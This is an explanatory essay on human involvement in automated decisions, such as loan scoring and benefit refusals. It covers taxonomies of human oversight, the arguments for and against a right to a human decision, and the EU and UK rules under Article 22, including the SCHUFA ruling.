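# Human review of automated decisions and the risks of fully optimising systems

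## Automated decisions, human involvement and optimisation

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that a computer system produces using either fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Lenders use such systems to decide on credit, employers to sort job applicants, and public agencies to work out benefits. Laws in many countries require a person to make the decision, check it, or be able to overturn it when someone complains. European law, and much of the law modelled on it, applies only to significant decisions, meaning those with legal effects on a person or effects of similar weight, such as the refusal of credit, work or benefits. Another test is whether the decision was solely automated, meaning that the system reached it without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the person involved has the information, competence, time and authority to change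 the outcome, and uses them.

Many automated systems choose whichever decision does best on some measured quantity, then learn from the results. Someone who can reverse a single decision may have no say over which quantity the system optimises, so it helps to distinguish these two kinds of control. An imaginary lender can illustrate both.

### One loan application

An applicant asks the lender online for a loan of €4,000. He enters his income, rent and job on a form, and the lender buys a record of his past debts from a credit bureau. A model trained on the lender's earlier loans uses these data to calculate a score, which in this case is an estimate *p* of the probability that he will fail to repay. Suppose the lender earns €400 on a loan that is repaid and loses €3,600 on one that is not. Its expected profit is then 400(1 − *p*) − 3,600*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 400/4,000,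 or 10 per cent, so the lender uses 10 per cent as its cut-off. The applicant scores 12 per cent, which means the lender would expect to lose €80 on him, and the software sends a refusal within seconds.

People could act at many points along this path. Before anyone applied, managers chose the data, the past loans the model learned from, and the cut-off. A clerk could check the bureau's record before the model scores it, in case it contains somebody else's debt. A loan officer could read the file alongside the score and make the decision herself, or the lender could require her signature before any refusal goes out. A supervisor could watch the refusals and halt the software if they suddenly doubled. If the applicant objects after the letter arrives, an employee could reopen the file. Once a month, an analyst could compare scores with repayments and move the cut-off.

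It can be hard to tell which step in this chain is the decision. If the bureau supplied the score and the lender always followed it, the bureau arguably made the decision. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, that the Court of Justice of the EU has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) similarly argued about an earlier law that an output called "advice" can still be a decision if the organisation is likely to act on it.

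### Gates, switches and reviews on request

A lender has a human in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person acts on it. It has a human on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. That person overrides the system's output by replacing it with a different decision.

People use these phrases loosely. Baum and Laux complain that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is a gate, and their act is part of producing the decision (Baum and Laux's term is "constitutive"). If the decision is made anyway, the person is a switch, who can correct the process but isn't needed for it to run. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, the computer at level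 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. On the scale, this is one more increment, but Baum and Laux think it changes the human's role in kind. The lender example supports their view. If the loan officer is off sick, an applicant gets no decision under the first rule but is still refused on time under the second.

The same test applies to a supervisor who watches and lets everything pass. If the lender requires her signature, she is in the loop, however routinely she signs. Otherwise she is on the loop, and a refusal takes effect without any action from her. A lender can have both arrangements, for instance by requiring signatures only on refusals, so the label always applies to a particular kind of decision.

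A person on the loop can also act at different times. Baum and Laux call the role synchronous when she can stop a decision before it takes effect. This includes checking a batch of refusals that a lender has held overnight. The role is asynchronous when she reads the logs later and adjusts how the system will treat future applicants. It is anticipatory when she sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the software may never count a postcode against anyone. Only a synchronous supervisor can single out the current applicant and change his result.

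Human review, in which a person examines a particular decision, may happen before the decision takes effect or on request afterwards. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, illustrate the difference with two examples from a 2020 European Commission white paper. In the first, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. In the second, an AI system may reject a credit card application if human review is possible afterwards. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the human in the second example as out of the loop, because the refusal has already taken effect by the time anyone reviews it.

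The timing of review also determines whose files get read. An officer who reviews refusals only on request, instead of signing every one, sees only the applicants who suspect a mistake and take the trouble to object. Bygrave describes a case she would miss. An automated service offers someone a loan but ignores facts about his life that would have earned him a larger one on better terms. He has no reason to complain, because the offer looks good to him.

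Review on request does not fit neatly into Baum and Laux's scheme. It happens too late to be synchronous, but it can change the individual decision, which someone in their asynchronous role cannot do. The simplest solution is to treat the review as a second decision process, with the reviewer as its gate. Baum and Laux's definitions allow this, since both accept that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process.

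None of this guarantees that the person's involvement helps. An officer who signs refusals without reading them is in the loop but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone whom the organisation has prepared and placed to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They suggest that such a person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who merely approves the system's decisions. Their argument rests on definitions and doesn't establish how often organisations manage to create such overseers.

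They also ask whether the score is just one input to the officer's judgement or shapes how she judges. If she reads the bank statements and weighs the score as one more fact, she could in principle have reached her view without it. But after ten years of working with scores, she may see risk as the model does, even when she overrules it, which makes her a weaker check on its characteristic errors. This differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a system's output despite having evidence against it.

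### How much the person can change

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by how often a person's answer can affect the result. They use the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, in this case a human, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers leave different sets of outcomes possible, and the power to halt the program with no result does not count.

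Human involvement is called trivial monitoring if the officer never gets a real question to answer. The lender's software computes "refuse", and she can let the refusal through or stop it, so any output depends on the application data alone. In an endpoint action, she answers exactly one real question, which comes last, and her answer is the result. The software shows the score and the possible offers, and she chooses between a refusal, the full loan and €2,500. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction, because the program converts each application into a single question for her. An involved interaction (a Turing reduction) has more than one real question, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand. The officer corrects the applicant's income, has the model score him again, asks for payslips and tries a smaller loan, continuing until she is satisfied.

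Chiodo and colleagues hold that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly because each real question to the person reveals something about what the program is doing at that point. They also hold that it makes responsibility for the result harder to assign. Their claim concerns what a program could achieve with a given person's help, and does not show that she will answer well or that a lender with thousands of applications will give her the time.

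Chiodo and colleagues point out that the mathematics also leaves out human limits. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, which is more than a million. A loan officer can answer twenty questions but could never use the list. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which arrangement a lender really has, because software can collect an officer's answers without using them.

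The two taxonomies can give the same person opposite labels. Suppose a loan officer must sign each refusal but can only sign or block it. For Baum and Laux, she is in the loop because no refusal goes out without her. For Chiodo and colleagues, she is a trivial monitor, a position they liken to being on the loop, because she cannot change the refusal into anything else. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more in lending. If she blocks a refusal but cannot approve the loan, the applicant still has no money, just as if she had signed the refusal.

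### Who is in charge of the objective

The officer in all these arrangements takes the 10 per cent cut-off, and the reason for it, as given. The objective is the quantity that a system's builders have it maximise or minimise; for this lender, it is expected profit. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing someone actually wants. The lender would like to know whether an applicant can afford the loan, but its records show only which earlier borrowers stopped paying, so the model predicts that instead. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise for it.)

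In a feedback loop, a system's decisions change the data used for its later decisions. The lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the model wrongly puts seasonal workers at 12 per cent, the software refuses them, so the lender gets no repayment data to correct the estimate, and the next version of the model repeats the mistake.

Someone is in charge of the objective if she can change the target, the proxy or the limits within which the system pursues them. This is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call "human-in-command", where people determine a system's high-level functioning. Baum and Laux's anticipatory role also overlaps with it, provided people can revisit the limits once they see how the system behaves. Baum and Laux regard a choice that nobody can revisit as mere design.

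A fully optimising system chooses decisions to maximise a measured objective and updates itself on the results, and nobody can refuse a decision or change the objective. The lender would have such a system if its software set the cut-off and interest rate according to what raised profit last month and retrained the model every night, while no employee could approve a refused applicant or choose a different target. If one officer had real power to override decisions, the system would no longer meet this definition, but the software would still optimise for profit in every file she did not open.

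### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The idea that a machine should not make the final decision about a person entered data-protection law in France. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to the scandal over SAFARI, a plan to link all the data the government held on citizens through a unique identifier. A government bill of August 1976 provided that no court or administrative decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could be based solely on automated processing. Parliament then extended the rule to private bodies and limited it to processing that produces a profile of the person or their personality.

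The definitive text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law in 1978. Article 2 prohibited administrative and private decisions from having such a profile as their *sole* basis ("seul fondement"), and prohibited court decisions from having one as a basis at all. Under that rule, the lender could have used its score if something else also supported the refusal. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them.

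Few countries followed. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data-protection directive, a type of EU law that member states must write into their own. The proposal repeated the French formula almost word for word, without exceptions. The European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments then added some. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected them, and that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness. A lender could still automate its decisions on loan contracts if it granted the applicant's request or had suitable safeguards, such as a way for the applicant to give their point of view.

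Article 15 was weaker than it sounds. It required member states to create a right, but Bygrave pointed out that a state could comply by letting automated decisions stand until someone exercised that right. Even then, on his reading, a lender only had to review its criteria critically and could keep them unchanged. Lazcoz and de Hert report that authorities rarely enforced the provision and that organisations easily got around it.

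Article 15 was succeeded by Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. Article 22 expressly lists human intervention among the safeguards for some solely automated decisions. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a broader rule. Its 2014 text would have required human assessment wherever significant profiling was based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which would have covered a lender whose officer nearly always follows the score. Djeffal's collection of the drafts shows that the final compromise kept "solely" but dropped "predominantly". In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) found that Article 22 on its face protects people more strongly than Article 15 did, though they had doubts about it.

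## Reasons for requiring a human decision, and the objections

Lawmakers have required human decisions, but Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction has clearly justified a right to one. He adds that people choose the data and goals of every automated system, so the right is meaningful only if a person must act after the system has assessed the individual. Defenders of the right give four main reasons: people catch errors, people can weigh circumstances that the rule-makers did not foresee, being judged only by a machine offends dignity, and someone must answer for the result.

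Two imaginary cases help to show when each reason applies. In the first, a woman claims a benefit for people with little money, and software refuses her because her bank account holds €14,000 and the limit is €10,000. The balance is correct, but her neighbours collected the money for a funeral, and she will pay it to the undertaker next week. In the second, a camera records a car parked for three hours in a two-hour bay, and software sends the driver a €40 fine, which he agrees is for a genuine overstay.

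### Catching errors

The argument from accuracy is that human review leaves fewer people with a wrong decision. It has three premises: automated systems make mistakes that harm people, a reviewer who looks at the file can find some of those mistakes, and she will introduce fewer mistakes than she corrects.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives an example of the first. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and, if they did not respond, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Nobody at the agency had to look at the case. An audit later found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have had a different mix of cases, and an error rate of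 44 per cent is still very bad.

Huq thinks the remedy for a bad system is a better system, and that software already makes fewer errors than people in many tasks that both could do. He cites an estimate that using a model to guide release decisions after domestic violence arraignments could cut the share of released defendants who offend again from 20 to 10 per cent. Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict violence by individuals.

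He also attacks the third premise. Suppose software decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 60 per cent of the errors, or 300. If she also reverses 4 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 380 errors, and the total rises to 580. In general, let the software be wrong in a share *e* of cases, and let the reviewer correct a share *c* of its errors and reverse a share *s* of its correct decisions. She reduces the number of errors only when *ce* > *s*(1 − *e*). In this example, she must reverse fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the correct decisions. If the software's error rate fell to 1 per cent, her limit would fall to about 0.6 per cent, so she has to be more careful as the software improves. Huq cites studies of probation officers whose overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

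Defenders can still make the narrower claim that a person should review only the refusals that applicants contest. An applicant who objects may have information that the software lacked. Huq gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it.

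Huq objects even to this. Undeserving applicants will appeal too (he calls them "Elizabeth Taylors"), and a reviewer has no easy way to tell them apart from the Catherines. People with money or education are more likely to appeal. If the reviewer wrongly grants a claim, that money is unavailable to someone who needs it. He would rather spend the reviewer's time auditing the system and improving its data, which could help everyone it misjudges.

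Whether an appeal is worth its cost depends on figures that differ between programmes. But audits and better data take time, and Catherine Taylor needed housing in the meantime. An agency also has to find the errors in its data before it can fix them, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help find them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, favour both an individual right to contest decisions and regulation of the whole system.

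The need for accuracy is no reason to review either the parking fine or the benefit claim. The fine contains no error, and the software refused the claim by applying the correct limit to the correct balance, so an auditor would count the refusal as accurate.

### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

The claimant complains that her balance is a poor guide to what she has to live on. Software usually sorts people by features that someone chose beforehand, and some people have relevant circumstances that those features leave out. The argument for giving her a human decision is that justice requires the decision-maker to consider such circumstances, and only a person can do so. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness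 who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can adjust it.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a more demanding version. By individual justice he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them, and he argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. A trained model cannot meet it, however much data it has, because the model generalises from previous cases. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that courts' use of predictions from population data conflicts with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

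But people generalise too. A loan officer with ten years' experience can hardly avoid comparing an applicant with earlier ones. Huq points out that an agency can give software evidence about the individual, while a human official may rely on statistics. He does see a difference when the question is what somebody did, and illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who sees the blue screen would have believed something else if it had been another colour, but the owner, who is out and relies on the nine-tenths figure, would have believed it was blue regardless. Penalties based on the owner's kind of evidence cannot deter people, because they do not depend on what anyone did. The parking camera's evidence does depend on what happened, since it recorded that car in that bay. Most official uses of machine learning,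 however, predict what people will do, and Huq sees no general objection to using statistics about groups for that.

Discretion also makes the result depend on which official someone gets. The US federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm, bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Huq cites research by Crystal Yang, who found that differences between judges doubled afterwards, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

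This is good evidence that discretion reduces consistency, but guidelines can be consistent and still be too harsh on everybody. Crootof and colleagues cite a study which found that federal judges who ignored the guidelines almost always sentenced below the recommended range. Huq concedes that nobody can call a disparity unwarranted without some idea of what punishment is for. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more broadly that people's flaws do not show that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations. That does not explain the six months, though. Anyone who wants officials to have discretion has to tolerate some variation of this kind or find a way to limit it, perhaps by requiring written reasons that a tribunal can compare.

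Huq also objects that lawmakers often exclude unforeseen facts on purpose. A driver has much less room to argue about a speed limit of 50 miles an hour than about an instruction to "drive reasonably". Where lawmakers have chosen a fixed rule like the speed limit, a human reviewer cannot take into account the facts that someone wants to raise. This objection seems right about the parking fine. The council could have told its wardens to fine inconsiderate parking, but it chose a two-hour limit, which drivers can understand and which prevents wardens from making exceptions for their friends.

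It is less convincing about the benefit claim. The €10,000 limit is a proxy for need, and whoever set it probably didn't consider money collected for a funeral. If the law allows officials to disregard money that a claimant holds for others, she needs to reach an official who can use that power. If it doesn't, an official can only refuse her again, and her complaint is really with the lawmakers.

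Newer software also casts doubt on the premise that only a person can take in unforeseen facts. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for generative AI to recommend rulings on unemployment benefits, working from hearing transcripts and documents. If a claimant mentioned a funeral collection at her hearing, the transcript would include it even if the form had no box for it. The software might still give it too little weight, but it would have the information. Binns's version of the argument is unaffected, because he objects to generalising from earlier cases, not to a shortage of facts. However, an official who followed his ideal and never compared a claim with earlier ones could not make sure that she treated like cases alike.

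### Judged only by a machine

Crootof and colleagues distinguish between strong and weak versions of the argument from dignity. The strong version is that deciding something important about a person by computation alone wrongly reduces her to an object, and that involving another human reduces that wrong. Bygrave similarly worried that the records held about people, their "data shadows", would come to matter more than the people themselves.

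Huq thinks the word dignity is too vague to support much of an argument without a fuller moral theory. A survey he cites found five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions alone. He also doubts that people treat each other with more dignity than machines do. The benefit claimant might prefer uploading the undertaker's invoice to explaining a death to a hurried official who may take a dislike to her. He says the wish to deal with a human might be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary that supports Huq, also predicts that public preferences for human decisions will fade in time.

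For now, people do seem to prefer that a human decide, but not very strongly. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. But it mattered far more to them whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party.

The strong argument holds that being judged by software alone is degrading in itself, which also implies that the driver has suffered a minor indignity even though he accepts his parking fine. Defenders usually avoid this awkward implication by limiting the argument to significant decisions. They then need to explain why it is degrading for software to refuse someone a loan but not to fine him €40.

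In the weak argument, the human official matters because she listens to the claimant's account, gives reasons, and allows the claimant to contest them. A process without these things treats the claimant as less than a participant in her own case. An official who glances at the screen and repeats the refusal does none of this, so Huq's complaints about bad officials don't refute the argument. They do suggest that the claimant should be able to ask for a person, rather than having to face one. The driver might want a person too, hoping for mercy, but Huq answers that mercy is by its nature something nobody has a right to.

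### Someone to answer for it

Someone harmed by a wrong decision should be able to get an explanation and a remedy from whoever is responsible. Software cannot be responsible in that sense, because it cannot pay compensation, lose a job or feel ashamed, so a person has to be. Elish (2019) accepts this in *Moral Crumple Zones*, since holding machines to account would do nothing for justice. But the argument does not establish which person should be responsible, and Elish shows how often the wrong one gets the blame.

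A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the control room's design or to managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

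In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The car's software had misclassified her, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have deserved some of the blame, since there were questions about whether she had been watching her phone. The case could still be an example of a moral crumple zone, in which an operator takes more of the blame than her share of control would justify.

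This differs from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to plan it. Designers give the operator formal authority and a duty to step in, and when she fails, her mistake is the most visible. The operator isn't always blamed, however. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it.

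Elish writes mostly about accidents, but an office can create a moral crumple zone too. Under the Nevada plan, a human referee reviews each AI recommendation and signs the ruling if she agrees. The state hoped to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. If she disagrees, she revises the ruling and the department investigates the discrepancy. Signing is therefore quicker and avoids an investigation. If the software overlooks a claimant's explanation and the referee signs, the refusal goes out under her name.

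Crootof and colleagues reply that a person can fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. If she lacks them, the claimant should instead hold responsible the people who bought the software, set the limit or allotted the five minutes. Huq says that automated decisions have human reasons behind them, which designers supply long before anyone applies. He uses this point to argue against human decisions, but it also means that designers and managers can be asked to defend those reasons. For example, the official in charge of parking can answer for 10,000 fines without having read any of them.

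### Saying what the person is for

The person has a different job under each of the four arguments. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind. Four cover the arguments above: correcting the system's errors, biases and failures to fit the circumstances; justifying its decisions; protecting dignity; and being accountable. The other five are taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down, slowing it down, helping people use it, keeping a human in a job, and serving as a sign that somebody has acted on the risks.

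A person equipped for one role may be useless in another. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it but may not need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs neither the understanding nor the power. Crootof and colleagues therefore warn lawmakers against requiring a person without specifying her role. Nobody can train her, design her screen or judge her performance without knowing what that role is. Five minutes per ruling may be enough for the Nevada referee to sign it, but far too little for her to check the hearing evidence.

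Leaving the role vague can also hide somebody's interests. A profession that wants to keep its jobs may claim that the public needs its members to catch errors, even when better software would catch more. Saving the jobs may still be worthwhile, but the public can weigh that aim only if someone states it.

Crootof and colleagues call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that software handles context badly and people handle it well, so they add a person and expect to get the strengths of both. But once the work is automated, the person has to watch for rare failures, which people do poorly, and she loses the skills she no longer practises. Crootof and colleagues take no common position on whether people or machines should decide, but they recommend regulating the whole arrangement, including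 the software, the person's training and the organisation around them.

### If the machine is more accurate

If careful tests show that the benefit software makes fewer mistakes than officials do, accuracy is not a good reason to have officials redo every claim. It may still be a good reason to have them hear appeals, because the software can be wrong about a few people whom an official could easily have helped. Catherine Taylor's case would be just as easy to correct even if the background check were right about nearly everybody else.

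Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce. In statistics, a lender's model is well calibrated if about 12 per cent of the applicants it scores at 12 per cent fail to repay. Huq has broader concerns in mind, including privacy and discrimination, but the statistical meaning raises a difficulty because calibration is a property of groups. If 12 per cent of all applicants fail to repay, a model that gives everyone a score of 12 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but the lender cannot use it to distinguish one applicant from another.

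Huq would say that a mistake in one case does not by itself wrong anyone, and that the better question is whether the system was flawed. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so they accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person. But they also hear appeals, and the court's general accuracy would not satisfy a defendant with new evidence.

Greater accuracy affects the argument from individual justice least, because the objection is to what the tests measured. In those tests, refusing the woman with the funeral money counted as a success. More accurate software would refuse her more reliably, unless someone changed the rule or gave the software a way to take her explanation into account. She still has a reason to want an official with discretion, if the law gives officials any. The weak argument from dignity also holds as long as software cannot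 consider her objection and respond to it properly. However accurate the software is, some person has to answer for it, although that person could be the head of the agency.

This leaves little reason to require a human decision on the parking fine. The driver should be able to show that the camera misread a number plate, and someone at the council should have to defend the scheme, but neither requires a person to approve the fine before it goes out. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) goes further than most critics and concludes that the right has failed on every one of its justifications, from accuracy to dignity. He argues that a human in the loop is not enough and that the law should foster human agency by other means. Those could still include giving the benefit claimant someone to tell about the funeral.

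## Which decisions EU and UK data-protection law covers

Whether the benefit claimant or the parked driver can legally insist on human review depends first on which decisions the law covers. In the EU, the main definition is in Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly". The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 replaced it with looser rules in Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR.

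### A decision, solely automated, with significant effects

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. In it, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that Article 22(1) applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

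The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, relying on recital 71. Recitals, which form the regulation's preamble, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the regulation. According to recital 71, a decision can include a "measure". Its two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention.

Even simple software can make solely automated decisions. Article 22 mentions profiling (using automated processing to evaluate things like someone's finances, health or reliability) as only one kind of automated processing. Software that compares a claimant's bank balance with a €10,000 limit therefore meets this condition, just as a trained model does.

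A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as the loss of a benefit they are legally entitled to. The wording sets no minimum size. A €40 parking fine creates a duty to pay, so a council that issues fines automatically seems to come under Article 22. (If the country treats illegal parking as a crime, a separate directive on criminal offences may apply instead.) A non-legal effect counts only if it is of similar weight, which is the hardest part of the definition to apply.

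### The exceptions, and sensitive data

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions with these effects in three situations. The first is when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. The second is when EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. The third is when the person has given explicit consent.

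An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 refers only to "suitable measures". The CJEU relied on recital 71 to hold that these must include at least the same three rights, sound statistical methods, and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It added that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy. A parliament therefore can't prevent people from challenging an agency's automated decisions merely by passing a law that permits its software.

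The exceptions mostly affect when a person becomes involved. Unless one applies, the organisation must involve a person before the decision takes effect. If one does apply, the software can decide alone, and a person reviews the decision only if someone affected by it asks. An exception would therefore let the lender that refused a €4,000 loan within seconds pay an officer to consider only the complaints rather than every application.

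Article 22(4) also limits the use of sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An automated decision may be based on such data only if the person gives explicit consent or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases. If the lender's software read bank statements and lowered an applicant's chances because he made regular payments to a clinic, the lender could not justify this by relying on the loan contract.

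### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people a "right", which could mean that organisations may automate these decisions until somebody objects. Bygrave read the 1995 directive as leaving member states that option. Article 22 could also be read as banning these decisions outside the exceptions, whether or not anyone objects.

The exceptions fit the second reading better. If the article gave only a right to object, an exception for people who had explicitly consented would mainly stop them from changing their minds. A right to object would also help few people, since applicants may not be able to tell from a refusal letter that nobody read their application.

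The CJEU chose the ban, saying that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that someone can infringe it even if the affected person doesn't invoke it. The court gave little argument for this beyond citing its Advocate General, who advises the judges. Under this reading, if no exception covers the lender, it broke the law when its software sent the refusal, even if the applicant never objected and went to another bank.

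### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells scores predicting, for example, whether a person will repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the decisions. The data-protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

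The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision. The concept of a decision was broad enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly at the very least, even though SCHUFA itself did not refuse the loan.

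The judges also said there would be a gap in legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would have taken no decision, and the bank could not give it to her, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

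The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that whether the score was a decision therefore depended on a factual finding about the bank. For example, an agency might sell the same score to two banks. The first might refuse 98 of every 100 applicants who score badly, while loan officers at the second might read such applicants' bank statements and lend to 40 of every 100. The score would be a decision about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's, although the agency's software did the same thing for both. The agency has to find out how its customers use the score before it knows its own duties, and the CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

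The SCHUFA ruling also restores part of what lawmakers dropped when they removed "predominantly" from the drafts of Article 22. If a bank officer considers each application, the bank's refusals are not solely automated, but the credit agency's score still comes under Article 22 if the officer nearly always follows it.

It is less clear whether a score counts as a decision when the lender calculates it itself, as in the €4,000 example. The broad meaning of "decision" suggests that it could. But the argument about a gap in protection is much weaker, because the lender has the information about its own model, and the CJEU referred specifically to situations with three parties. The question matters only if the lender's officer is meaningfully involved and still agrees with the score almost every time. If she isn't meaningfully involved, the refusal itself is solely automated and nobody needs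 to classify the score.

Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the agency that provides the score, whereas before it might have seemed to fall only on the lender. An agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores needs one of the exceptions even to produce them. It must also tell people about the logic involved and have someone who can review a disputed score.

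OQ's loan contract would have been with the bank, not SCHUFA, and the Wiesbaden court thought SCHUFA needed authorisation by law. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act sets conditions for scoring, such as requiring the data to be relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The court seriously doubted that this was enough, because the act regulates how companies use a score but not how they produce one. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden for the court to decide whether the German rule is a valid exemption.

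### The UK since February 2026

The UK's new articles cover roughly the same decisions but permit far more of them. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, explains that the articles apply to solely automated decisions that are also "significant decisions", the UK GDPR's term for those with a legal or similarly significant effect.

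Suppose the lender has offices in Dublin and Belfast. In Dublin, it needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before its software may refuse applicants without human involvement. In Belfast, if it uses no sensitive data, it needs only the legal basis that any use of personal data requires. The ICO discusses several such bases, including legitimate interests, which lets an organisation use data for its own purposes unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them. The lender must then give applicants information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention.

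An applicant in Belfast may notice little difference, because the Dublin lender would probably rely on an exception and owe him similar safeguards. The reform matters more to organisations that have no contract with the person, no consent and no law authorising the decision. A British agency in SCHUFA's position could try to rely on legitimate interests. It might also argue that its score isn't a decision, since UK courts don't have to follow the CJEU's judgment, which came after the UK left the EU.

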